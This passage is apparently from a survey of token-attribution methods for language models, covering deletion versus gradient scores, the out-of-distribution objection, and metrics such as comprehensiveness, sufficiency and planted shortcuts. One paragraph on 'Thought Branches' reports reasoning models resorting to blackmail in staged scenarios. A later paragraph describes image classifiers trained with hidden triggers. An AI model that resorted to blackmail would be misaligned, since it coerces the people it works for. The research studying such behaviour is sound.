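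A low score from either method doesn't show that the model would detect when the text stopped making sense. Removing words also changed the scores abruptly. In one question, removing a single low-scoring word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A ranking may therefore hold only for the exact text used to compute it.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence, and they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced texts. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's accuracy on these questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6 percent. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts had no such benefit.

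### What people expect a score to show

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject a common form of the objection, which is that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input caused the drop in confidence. They write that for a single trained model there is "no ambiguity" about the cause: someone replaced the words, and the prediction changed. Including texts with gaps in the training data might have changed the result, but it would also have produced a different model.

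Hase and colleagues object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but predictions on inputs unlike that data also depend on chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights. For example, suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each judgment by replacing the word with a mask token. Every score then depends on the model's prediction for the mask token, which was not in the sentiment training data. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something different from what people think they convey.

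They address this by training the model on texts with gaps. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5 to 50 percent of the tokens. Average accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points.

The training also changed how much removal mattered. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers searched at random for the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing these words lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models trained with gaps. The researchers take the difference as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the larger figure. The new models may also have learned to guess the label from whatever words were left, since their training rewarded this even when those words didn't support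 the label. Feng's group trained its models to be uncertain in that situation. Under either explanation, the results describe the retrained model, not the model already in use that a developer wants to explain.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words, using models that hadn't had the extra training. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the text had become. Blocking attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with BERT's mask token reduced accuracy least. In one comparison, accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. Averaging over likely substitutes was regularly more than 10 points below the best method.

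The poor result for substitutes is surprising, because they are meant to keep the text natural. Accuracy may be a misleading measure here. Replacing half the words in a film review with plausible new ones can change its verdict, so the model may not predict the original label even if the new text is natural.

### Substitutes in place of gaps

Kim and colleagues were early advocates of averaging over substitutes in text, and used BERT to estimate each substitute's probability. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so they skipped substitutes with a probability below 0.00001. The score is the difference between the log-odds of the prediction for the original text and the log-odds of the weighted average prediction.

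They compared this with replacing words with zeros, mostly on film reviews. Scores for words that people had tagged as neutral averaged 0.053 with substitutes and 0.175 with zeros. The averaging method also did better in a deletion-curve test, but that test resembled the averaging method because it replaced words with samples from BERT.

Averaging over substitutes measures how much the prediction depends on having this word instead of another that fits, while deletion measures the effect of having no word there. In a negative review, for instance, "bit" counted against the verdict because it softened "disappointing", whereas a likely substitute such as "very" would have strengthened it.

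Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use substitutes for language models and replace several words at once. Their method starts with random scores. In each round it picks, say, 30 percent of the tokens, replaces them with predictions from RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), and measures how far the probability of the original output falls. If the fall is d, each replaced token gains

ln [ (1 + d) / (1 − d) ]

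and every other token loses the same amount. If replacing a group that includes "keys" lowers the probability of "are" from 0.60 to 0.30 (invented), the change is ln(1.3/0.7), or 0.62. A softmax then turns the running scores into shares that add up to 1. The rounds end when the model still ranks the original output among its top three predictions after the method has replaced the lowest-scoring 70 percent of tokens.

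A token's final score measures how much worse the prediction tends to be when RoBERTa replaces that token along with a random set of others. This can reveal redundancy that deleting one token at a time misses, but the score also depends on which replacements RoBERTa proposes. If RoBERTa predicts "keys" again, the replacement doesn't test whether the model relies on that word.

Zhao and Shan tested their method on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. It had the best result in 17 of 18 averages over models or tasks, but the comparison left out gradient norms and single-word deletion. The test zeroed random entries of each word's embedding, and the word's score determined how many, so it too relied on inputs that don't correspond to any text.

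In their appendix, they test more directly whether natural substitutes help by also replacing words with random tokens, which usually produces nonsense. With RoBERTa's words, the method stopped after an average of 108 to 364 rounds, depending on the model, compared with more than 3,000 for random tokens. But when they disrupted the highest-scoring words, the scores from random tokens did better in all six models. Natural substitutes therefore made the method much faster but not clearly more faithful. The faithfulness result is hard to interpret because a test that damages embeddings may favor scores from similarly damaged texts.

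Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, repeat the out-of-distribution objection for Llama and Mistral models. They also respond with score-weighted random damage to the embeddings, which makes removal less abrupt but does not produce natural text.

### Resampling a reasoning trace

When a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, it can supply substitutes for a sentence in that chain. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and let a 14-billion-parameter model continue from there 100 times. They select the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence. The score is the KL divergence between the two distributions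 of answers. Every text in the comparison is one the model could have written, so the test avoids the unnatural text that deleting a word can produce.

The researchers analyzed 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences each. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had the highest scores. When they instead interrupted the model before and after a sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. The two rankings differ because a plan often makes the calculation that follows inevitable. If the model doesn't write the calculation in one sentence, it will probably write it in the next.

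Resampling shows where the model's reasoning could have gone differently. It doesn't measure how much the finished answer depends on a given sentence, because it regenerates everything after that sentence. It also works better on the model's own text than on a user's. The model could continue "The two" in many ways, but these continuations would provide little evidence of how it used "keys" in someone else's prompt.

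Bogdan and colleagues checked their resampling scores by blocking all attention to a sentence and measuring the effect on later ones. The average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and captures indirect as well as direct effects, but with correlations this low the two measures can still often disagree. They also acknowledge that blocking attention might push the model out of distribution.

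In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to four larger reasoning models in staged scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail. Removed content often reappeared later in the trace, so they resampled until it no longer did. Planning sentences then scored clearly higher than most other kinds, whereas all kinds had scored fairly similarly with a single resampling.

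They also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences from the same model's other traces mostly had effects close to zero. Resampled sentences, which the model produced at that exact point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the reasoning around the inserted sentence showed no reaction to it in 24.5 percent of cases for handwritten sentences and 11.4 percent for resampled ones. The sentences from the same model's other traces were fluent English, so correct grammar is apparently not enough, and a substitute may also have to fit what came before it.

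### Scoring with gaps, testing with natural text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh wanted to compare attribution methods without judging them on texts with missing words, so they trained a second language model, the editor, to fill the gaps. Each training example contained a text with 5 to 50 percent of its tokens masked, the text's label, and the original text. At test time, the editor received a different label and tried to fill the gaps to fit it.

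The method under test first ranks the words by how much each favors the model's answer over its second choice. The researchers mask the top 10 percent, let the editor rewrite them, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, they mask 20 percent, and so on up to 50 percent. The better the ranking, the fewer words should need rewriting before the answer changes. This test measures how well a ranking locates the words that can change an answer, which is related to but not the same as how much the original answer depended on each word.

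They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. One was fine-tuned for each classification task and the other to follow instructions in general. The six methods were gradient norms with the L1 and L2 norm, gradient times input, erasure (a deletion score that sets the word's embedding to zero), integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. These are the average percentages of tokens masked, over three editors and 200 texts per dataset (lower is better):

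| Method | Reviews (SST-2), fine-tuned | Reviews (IMDB), fine-tuned | News, fine-tuned | Reviews (SST-2), instruction-tuned | Reviews (IMDB), instruction-tuned | News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L1 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 33.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
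| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

Gradient norms did best on film reviews in the fine-tuned model, and erasure did almost as well. In the instruction-tuned model, every method was within about four points of random, and on news no method consistently did better than random. The differences look small partly because texts whose label never flipped count as 50 percent.

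Erasure scores words using unnatural inputs, but in a test on natural text it stayed within three points of the gradient norms in every column. If the broken inputs had made its scores meaningless, it should have done no better than random. This is probably the best evidence that deletion scores can be useful despite the objection. However, it comes from a small model and classification tasks, and the editors may sometimes have exploited shortcuts in the classifier.

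Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how unusual each altered text was to the model. They counted a text as out of distribution if its probability was lower than that of 99 percent of the original texts. When they removed the top-ranked words from SST-2 reviews, at most 2.3 percent of the texts were out of distribution for the fine-tuned model, compared with 20 to 81 percent for the instruction-tuned model, depending on which of three methods had ranked the words. When they replaced the words with unknown-word markers instead, the figure for the instruction-tuned model was more than 97 percent. Of the texts from the editors, 1 to 11 percent were out of distribution.

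The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring than they look. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect unusual text. A fine-tuned model may therefore give confident answers to nonsense, as Feng's models did.

### Replies to the objection

Testing a model on text with a missing word can be defended on the grounds that deployed models do receive broken text. Users leave out words, misspell them and paste in fragments, and Feng and colleagues point out that an incomplete question can leave a model unreasonably confident. The training data of large language models also includes plenty of imperfect writing, so one missing word may be less unusual for them than it was for older classifiers. A developer who expects such inputs has good reason to measure how a missing word affects the model. This defense is less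 helpful to someone who wants to know how the model processed a complete sentence.

Another reply is that gradients also depend on how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad run the model at points in the embedding space that don't correspond to any word. A plain gradient norm needs only the real text, but training rewards correct predictions for actual words and doesn't directly constrain how the output changes between them. Models can therefore make normal predictions but have misleading gradients, as those of Wang and colleagues did.

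### How much of the objection survives

For current large models, the objection seems weaker against single-word scores than against tests that remove many words. The instruction-tuned Gemma model's high failure rates are averages over texts with 10 to 50 percent of their tokens removed. Removing one word from a prompt of several hundred does much less damage, and removing a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text. The objection is strongest for short prompts and for words that a sentence needs to be grammatical, such as "keys" or "to" in the example sentence.

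A foil removes part of the problem. If the model's reaction to broken grammar affects "are" and "is" equally, it cancels out, as the effect of removing "to" did in the earlier invented example. A reaction that favors one verb still affects the score. For example, if the model relies on the nearest noun whenever a sentence makes no sense, the missing word will shift probability toward "is".

Developers can also check whether a result depends on how they removed the word. If "keys" ranks first whether they delete it, blank it out or replace it with "key", the broken sentence probably isn't the reason. The rankings may not agree, however. In the instruction-tuned model that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested, the editors largely agreed on which attribution methods were most faithful, but erasing words, masking them and blocking attention gave inconsistent results.

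The evidence so far comes mainly from small classifiers, models with a few billion parameters, and whole sentences in reasoning traces. A direct test would replace single words in ordinary prompts to a current open-weight model with gaps, placeholders and several natural substitutes, then measure how closely the resulting word rankings agree. Testing Hase and colleagues' claim about random starting weights would require training the same model several times and comparing the deletion scores. This is affordable for small models but would be very expensive for the largest ones.

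## How a score can be checked

Even if researchers agreed on a fair way to remove words, they could still disagree about which score is better. They have to check the scores against something observable, and which score does better depends largely on what they choose.

### Agreement with people

Some researchers compare scores with human judgments. Deiseroth and colleagues used answers that people had marked, and Yin and Neubig used a grammar rule. Such a test measures faithfulness only if the model relies on the same words as people do. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites a case where it doesn't. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", and BERT classifiers trained on these reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of the text when there is a rating. A person marking the evidence would probably choose the reviewer's complaints about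 the plot or the acting, so a score that agreed with this person would be wrong about the model.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most researchers therefore test scores on the model itself. DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most widely used measures in 2020. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define them for a text of L words as follows, where p is the probability of the original output and l runs from 0 to L:

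comprehensiveness = average over l of [ p(full text) − p(text without the top l words) ]

sufficiency = average over l of [ p(full text) − p(top l words alone) ]

Comprehensiveness, which summarizes the deletion curve, should be high. Sufficiency should be low, because the top words alone should restore most of the probability. Hase and colleagues average over a few chosen shares of the text instead of every l. They allow a separate set of words for each share, so the sets don't have to form a single ranking.

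In the running sentence, suppose that only "two" and "keys" can be removed and that the probabilities are the invented ones used earlier: 0.60 with both words, 0.55 with "keys" alone, 0.40 with "two" alone and 0.06 with neither. The two possible rankings then give:

| Ranking | Falls after removing 0, 1 and 2 words | Comprehensiveness | Falls when keeping 0, 1 and 2 words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
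| "keys", "two" | 0, 0.20, 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.54, 0.05, 0 | 0.20 |
| "two", "keys" | 0, 0.05, 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.54, 0.20, 0 | 0.25 |

Both measures favor the ranking that starts with "keys". With only two words they always agree, because removing one word is the same as keeping the other. In longer texts they can disagree. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." The word "great" may be enough for a positive verdict on its own, so a ranking that starts with it does well on sufficiency. But removing "great" changes little while "superb" and "beautiful" remain.

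### Why deletion tests favor deletion

Zhou and Shah prove that the deletion score gets the best possible result on two other common tests. One test removes the top-ranked word and checks whether the model's decision changes. The word with the highest deletion score is the one whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's original decision. If there are only two possible decisions, removing any other word is therefore no more likely to change that decision. The other test removes each word separately and correlates the effects with the scores. Since the deletion scores are those effects, the correlation is exactly 1.

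These results follow from the definitions, so they provide no evidence about what the model used. The L2 gradient norm would come first if researchers instead moved each word's embedding a tiny step in the direction that changes the output most, then correlated the output changes with the scores. This is because the norm is defined as the size of that change. Zhou and Shah make the general point that for every attribution method, someone can construct a test on which it comes first.

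Deleting one word at a time doesn't necessarily score best on tests that remove several words, because it misses redundancy between words. Zhou and Shah showed this with a version of RoBERTa that judges the sentiment of film reviews, on sentences averaging 19 words. They also searched directly for the ranking with the largest gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A 19-word sentence has more than 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so the search built rankings one word at a time and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

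| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Deletion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

SHAP and LIME, which remove words in combination, did better than single deletions, and the search that used the test itself did best. The gradient norm beat random rankings but scored well below the other methods. One likely reason is that it has no sign, so it can rank "cursory" near the top in "This movie is truly innovative although slightly cursory", even though removing that word would make a positive verdict more probable.

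Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use a method other than direct search to rank words if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure the quality of an explanation. One possible reason is that direct search exploits quirks of the test. They found little sign of this, since the ranking it produced also did well on average on other measures and on tests with a known answer. They still recommend judging explanations by whether they help people with an actual task.

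Deletion tests still have practical value because they measure how well a method predicts which removals will affect the output. Such predictions are useful if making them takes less computation than carrying out the removals. Liu and colleagues reported gains on these tests for Jacobian Scopes, as did Cohen-Wang and colleagues for AT2.

The measures are less suitable for comparing models. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents a way to inflate both by changing the model's confidence on the shortened texts, without changing the explanations or the model's predictions on the original texts. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.) If "are" has a probability of 0.60, removing the top words can lower it by at most 0.60, and keeping only those words can raise it by at most 0.40. A model that gave "are" a probability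 of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second would get the best possible result on both. Ordinary training can also affect a model's confidence on shortened texts, so a higher value in one model than in another is weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

### Conflicting results on one model

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded how much of the correct token's probability was left, then did the same while zeroing all the other tokens instead. The table shows the areas under the two curves for short factual statements and for questions about a passage:

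| Method | Facts, top tokens zeroed (lower is better) | Facts, others zeroed (higher is better) | Questions, top tokens zeroed (lower is better) | Questions, others zeroed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Plain gradients | 12.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 79.5 |
| Average attention weight | 6.6 | 25.8 | 17.1 | 89.5 |
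| Layer-wise target propagation | 5.8 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 92.5 |

Plain gradients were barely distinguishable from random scores. On questions, average attention weights at the last position did nearly as well as the researchers' own method, which passes the target token's output vector backward through a simplified version of the network. The comparison doesn't include single deletions.

Huang and Chan got a much better result for plain gradients on the same model with another test. They removed or inserted 5 percent of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's decision differed from the original. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, plain gradients scored 0.30 for removal, compared with 0.23 for random scores (higher is better), and 0.10 for insertion, compared with 0.21 (lower is better). The first study used different questions and measured probability rather than changed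 decisions, so it is not enough on its own to conclude that gradients do no better than chance on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Soft tests and the number of words kept

Huang and Chan study a version of Zhao and Shan's random-damage test that keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets it to zero. Let D be the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far two distributions are apart, between the model's predictions for the original and the damaged text. Then

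soft sufficiency = [ D(all zeros) − D(damaged text) ] / D(all zeros)

with negative values counted as zero. For soft comprehensiveness, each embedding is kept with a probability of one minus its score, and the result is D(damaged text) / D(all zeros). Higher is better for both.

The flaw is that the average score determines how much of the text survives. A method that scores every word 0.9 keeps about 90 percent of the words and so preserves the prediction well, although it doesn't distinguish between words at all. Huang and Chan found this effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

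| Method | Average number of tokens kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat both plain gradients and Value Zeroing because they kept far more tokens. (Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.)

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, with α = 0.5, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average rises from 0.42 to 0.60, and the ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. On the same film reviews, Value Zeroing now scores 0.592 for sufficiency, plain gradients 0.568 and random scores 0.551,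 which reverses the order in the table above.

The averages over five datasets were:

| Model | Measure | Plain gradients | Value Zeroing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sufficiency | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.878 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | Sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.365 |
| Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.490 | 0.516 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sufficiency | 0.603 | 0.593 | 0.510 |
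| Llama 3.1 70B | Comprehensiveness | 0.385 | 0.378 | 0.377 |

On sufficiency, plain gradients and Value Zeroing scored almost the same, and both clearly beat random scores. No method was best on every model: DeepLIFT came first on Llama 3.1 8B, and raw attention came first on the 70B model. On comprehensiveness, plain gradients and Value Zeroing each did worse than random scores on one of the three models.

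Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5, meaning the sufficiency test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context for the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. A third possibility is that a text with most of its embeddings set to zero is too far out of distribution for any ranking to preserve the prediction.

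Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness in all three models, but its lead on Llama 3.1 8B comes from one dataset, the yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40. That score is above 1 because the damaged texts moved the prediction further than an input of all zeros did. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.55, slightly behind Value Zeroing and raw attention, both at 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model from the same curves they report, which probably inflated its scores.

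### Planted shortcuts

Another approach is to make a model rely on known words and then check whether a score finds them. Bastings and colleagues did this with BERT and an LSTM. Their motivating example is a film review in which four methods disagree about the word "eastwood". The L2 gradient norm gives it the highest score of any word, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in between. A developer who suspects that the model reacts to actors' names can't tell from these scores which method to believe.

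To create a case with a known answer, the researchers added artificial tokens to copies of some training texts and set the labels to match the tokens. In the simplest version, one token always meant "positive" and another "negative". In the second version, these tokens determined the label only if a third token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. For the second and third versions, the researchers also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a token on its own did not predict the label.

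They then verified that the models had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model trained with shortcuts was right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50 percent of the time, which is chance. So the other words in these texts couldn't have produced the correct answers. Training with shortcuts hardly changed accuracy on ordinary texts.

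Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details such as the choice between a norm and a dot product, or between logits and probabilities, could make a large difference. This test provides stronger evidence than agreement with people, since no person would choose a meaningless token as evidence about a film. But the planted rules always hold and no other word repeats their information, so the test doesn't cover redundancy. The models are also old and small by current standards.

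### A secret message in a long text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) plant the answer in the prompt instead of in the training data. They hide a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long, unrelated text and end the prompt by asking for the password. If the model answers correctly, they score every token for its effect on "Yin" and compute the hit ratio, the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

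The baseline gives every token the same score, so its hit ratio is simply the relevant tokens' share of the text. It is 7.5 percent at 1,000 tokens and 1.88 percent at 4,000, which implies about 75 relevant tokens in each case. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B. The last two columns are calculated from the hit ratios and show how many times higher the average score was for a relevant token than for an irrelevant one:

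| Tokens | Equal scores | Gradient norm | AT2 | Attention bias | Gradient norm, relevant to irrelevant | Attention bias, relevant to irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 11.5% | 21.2% | 41.8% | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 2,000 | 3.8% | 8.2% | 18.3% | 31.7% | 2.3 | 11.9 |
| 3,000 | 2.5% | 4.4% | 12.3% | 25.5% | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| 4,000 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 18.8% | 1.2 | 12.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods become much less accurate as texts get longer. But much of the decline occurs because the small scores of irrelevant tokens add up. Suppose a method always gives relevant tokens ten times the score of irrelevant ones. It ranks tokens perfectly at every length, but its hit ratio falls from 45 percent at 1,000 tokens to 16 percent at 4,000 and 7 percent at 10,000. This problem especially affects gradient norms, which can't be negative, so small errors never cancel.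 The last two columns show no steady decline for either method, although the gradient norm has its lowest ratio at 4,000 tokens.

The hit ratio can also be low when the scores are useful. If "Yin" had 50 times the score of every other token in a text of 1,000, a developer would spot it at once, but the hit ratio would be only 11.8 percent, close to the gradient norm's 11.5. The published averages don't show whether gradient norms follow this pattern. The share of relevant tokens among the ten highest-scoring tokens would be more informative.

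The test assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. A correct answer doesn't show this, because the unrelated text could change the probability of "Yin" without changing which token is most probable. It takes up attention and moves the secret sentence to a different position. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in the text and found that the model consistently favored the first, so position affects its answer. Deleting the unrelated text one sentence at a time and recording the probability of "Yin" would test the assumption directly.

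A model can be sensitive at a position where the actual word contributes nothing, so the premise isn't even the right standard for a gradient norm. Replacing a distractor near the start with a sentence that gives a different password would probably change the answer. A score above zero there can measure sensitivity accurately, but it doesn't help find the source of "Yin".

The researchers' own method, attention bias optimization, adds a number αᵢ to the raw attention score of token i in every head and layer. It then adjusts these numbers over 50 to 200 steps to minimize

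−ln p(Yin) + λ × [ σ(α₁) + … + σ(α_L) ]

where σ is the sigmoid function and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favors extra attention to tokens that make "Yin" more probable, and the penalty pushes all the other values down. The final values are the scores. The method had by far the highest hit ratio at every length, but its penalty reduces exactly the many small scores that lower a hit ratio. It also measures how much extra attention to a token would help, which may be little if a head already puts nearly all its attention on "Yin".

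A more practical test in the same paper gives a better impression of gradient norms. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and checked whether Qwen3 14B still answered multiple-choice questions correctly:

| Method | 50% of tokens removed | 90% of tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 45.5% | 3.6% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% |
| Attention bias | 81.7% | 65.1% |

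Removing half the tokens by gradient norm worked almost as well as removing a tenth of them (80.5 percent). Scores that nearly failed the hit-ratio test were therefore good enough to shorten a prompt by half, though clearly worse than the alternatives for heavier cuts. This is also a deletion test, but it isn't circular, because deletion is the purpose here.

### Finding altered words

An adversarial attack changes a few words of a text so that a classifier mislabels it. The altered words are another kind of planted answer, and Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, tested whether importance scores can be used to find them. They attacked RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers with two methods that swap whole words and one, DeepWordBug, that introduces misspellings. To compute a word's gradient score, they took the L2 norm of the loss gradient at each of the word's tokens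 and summed the norms.

Gradient norms ranked the altered words higher than both attention rollout and a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. For Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, the top 20 words by gradient norm included more than 80 percent of the altered ones. For the most heavily altered reviews, attention rollout found less than 40 percent.

The ranking also helped detect adversarial attacks. Tuck and Verma masked the 20 top-ranked words one at a time, measured how far the model's representation of the text moved, and trained a small network to recognize attacked texts from those distances. On Yelp reviews attacked with the TextFooler method, the detector for RoBERTa was right 89.9 percent of the time when the words were ranked by gradient norm, 78.3 percent when they were ranked by attention rollout, and 77.4 percent when they were chosen at random.

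The result partly depends on how the attacks work. TextFooler and DeepWordBug choose which words to alter by their importance, and Tuck and Verma kept only attacks that succeeded. Gradient norms may therefore have found words the classifier already depended on before the attack. Misspelled words also tend to split into more pieces, which raises a summed score. That could explain why attention rollout, which Tuck and Verma also summed over pieces, was more competitive on DeepWordBug. The study didn't rank words by deletion score, so it can't show whether gradient-norm or deletion scores are better at this task.

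### The skeptics' case

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check of attribution maps, which involves replacing an image classifier's trained weights with random ones and computing the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Plain gradients passed, but the maps from some other methods hardly changed. Those maps had looked convincing because the methods worked much like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. Passing the check shows only that a score depends on the trained model, so the check can rule a method out but can't show that its ranking is right.

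In 2023, Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers to respond to a hidden trigger and measured how far the maps from 16 methods differed from a map of the trigger's true location. Nearly all the methods usually did worse than a blank map. Only Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering parts of the image, a form of deletion, consistently did better. The comparison has the same weakness as the hit ratio, since many small scores across a large background add up to a large error even if the trigger has the highest score. Still, the blank map was a low standard, because a map that marked only a single pixel of the trigger would have beaten it.

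A broader objection is that a score describes only one input, so it can't show how the model will behave on very different ones. A developer might learn just as much by running the model on test examples and looking for patterns in its errors. Critics point out that researchers haven't compared the two approaches directly. They make an exception for a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, which showed that token scores helped people write texts that fooled a classifier, although the work took a great deal of human effort.

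The objection is convincing against the claim that a list of scores explains a model, but weaker against narrow uses where someone can check the result without trusting the score. In Tenney and colleagues' restaurant example, the developer could confirm the copying error by reading the line and rerunning the corrected prompt. A misleading score would have wasted some time but would not have left the developer with a false belief about the model. The objection applies in full when no such check is possible, for example when an auditor wants to use a low score as proof that a model ignored a person's name.
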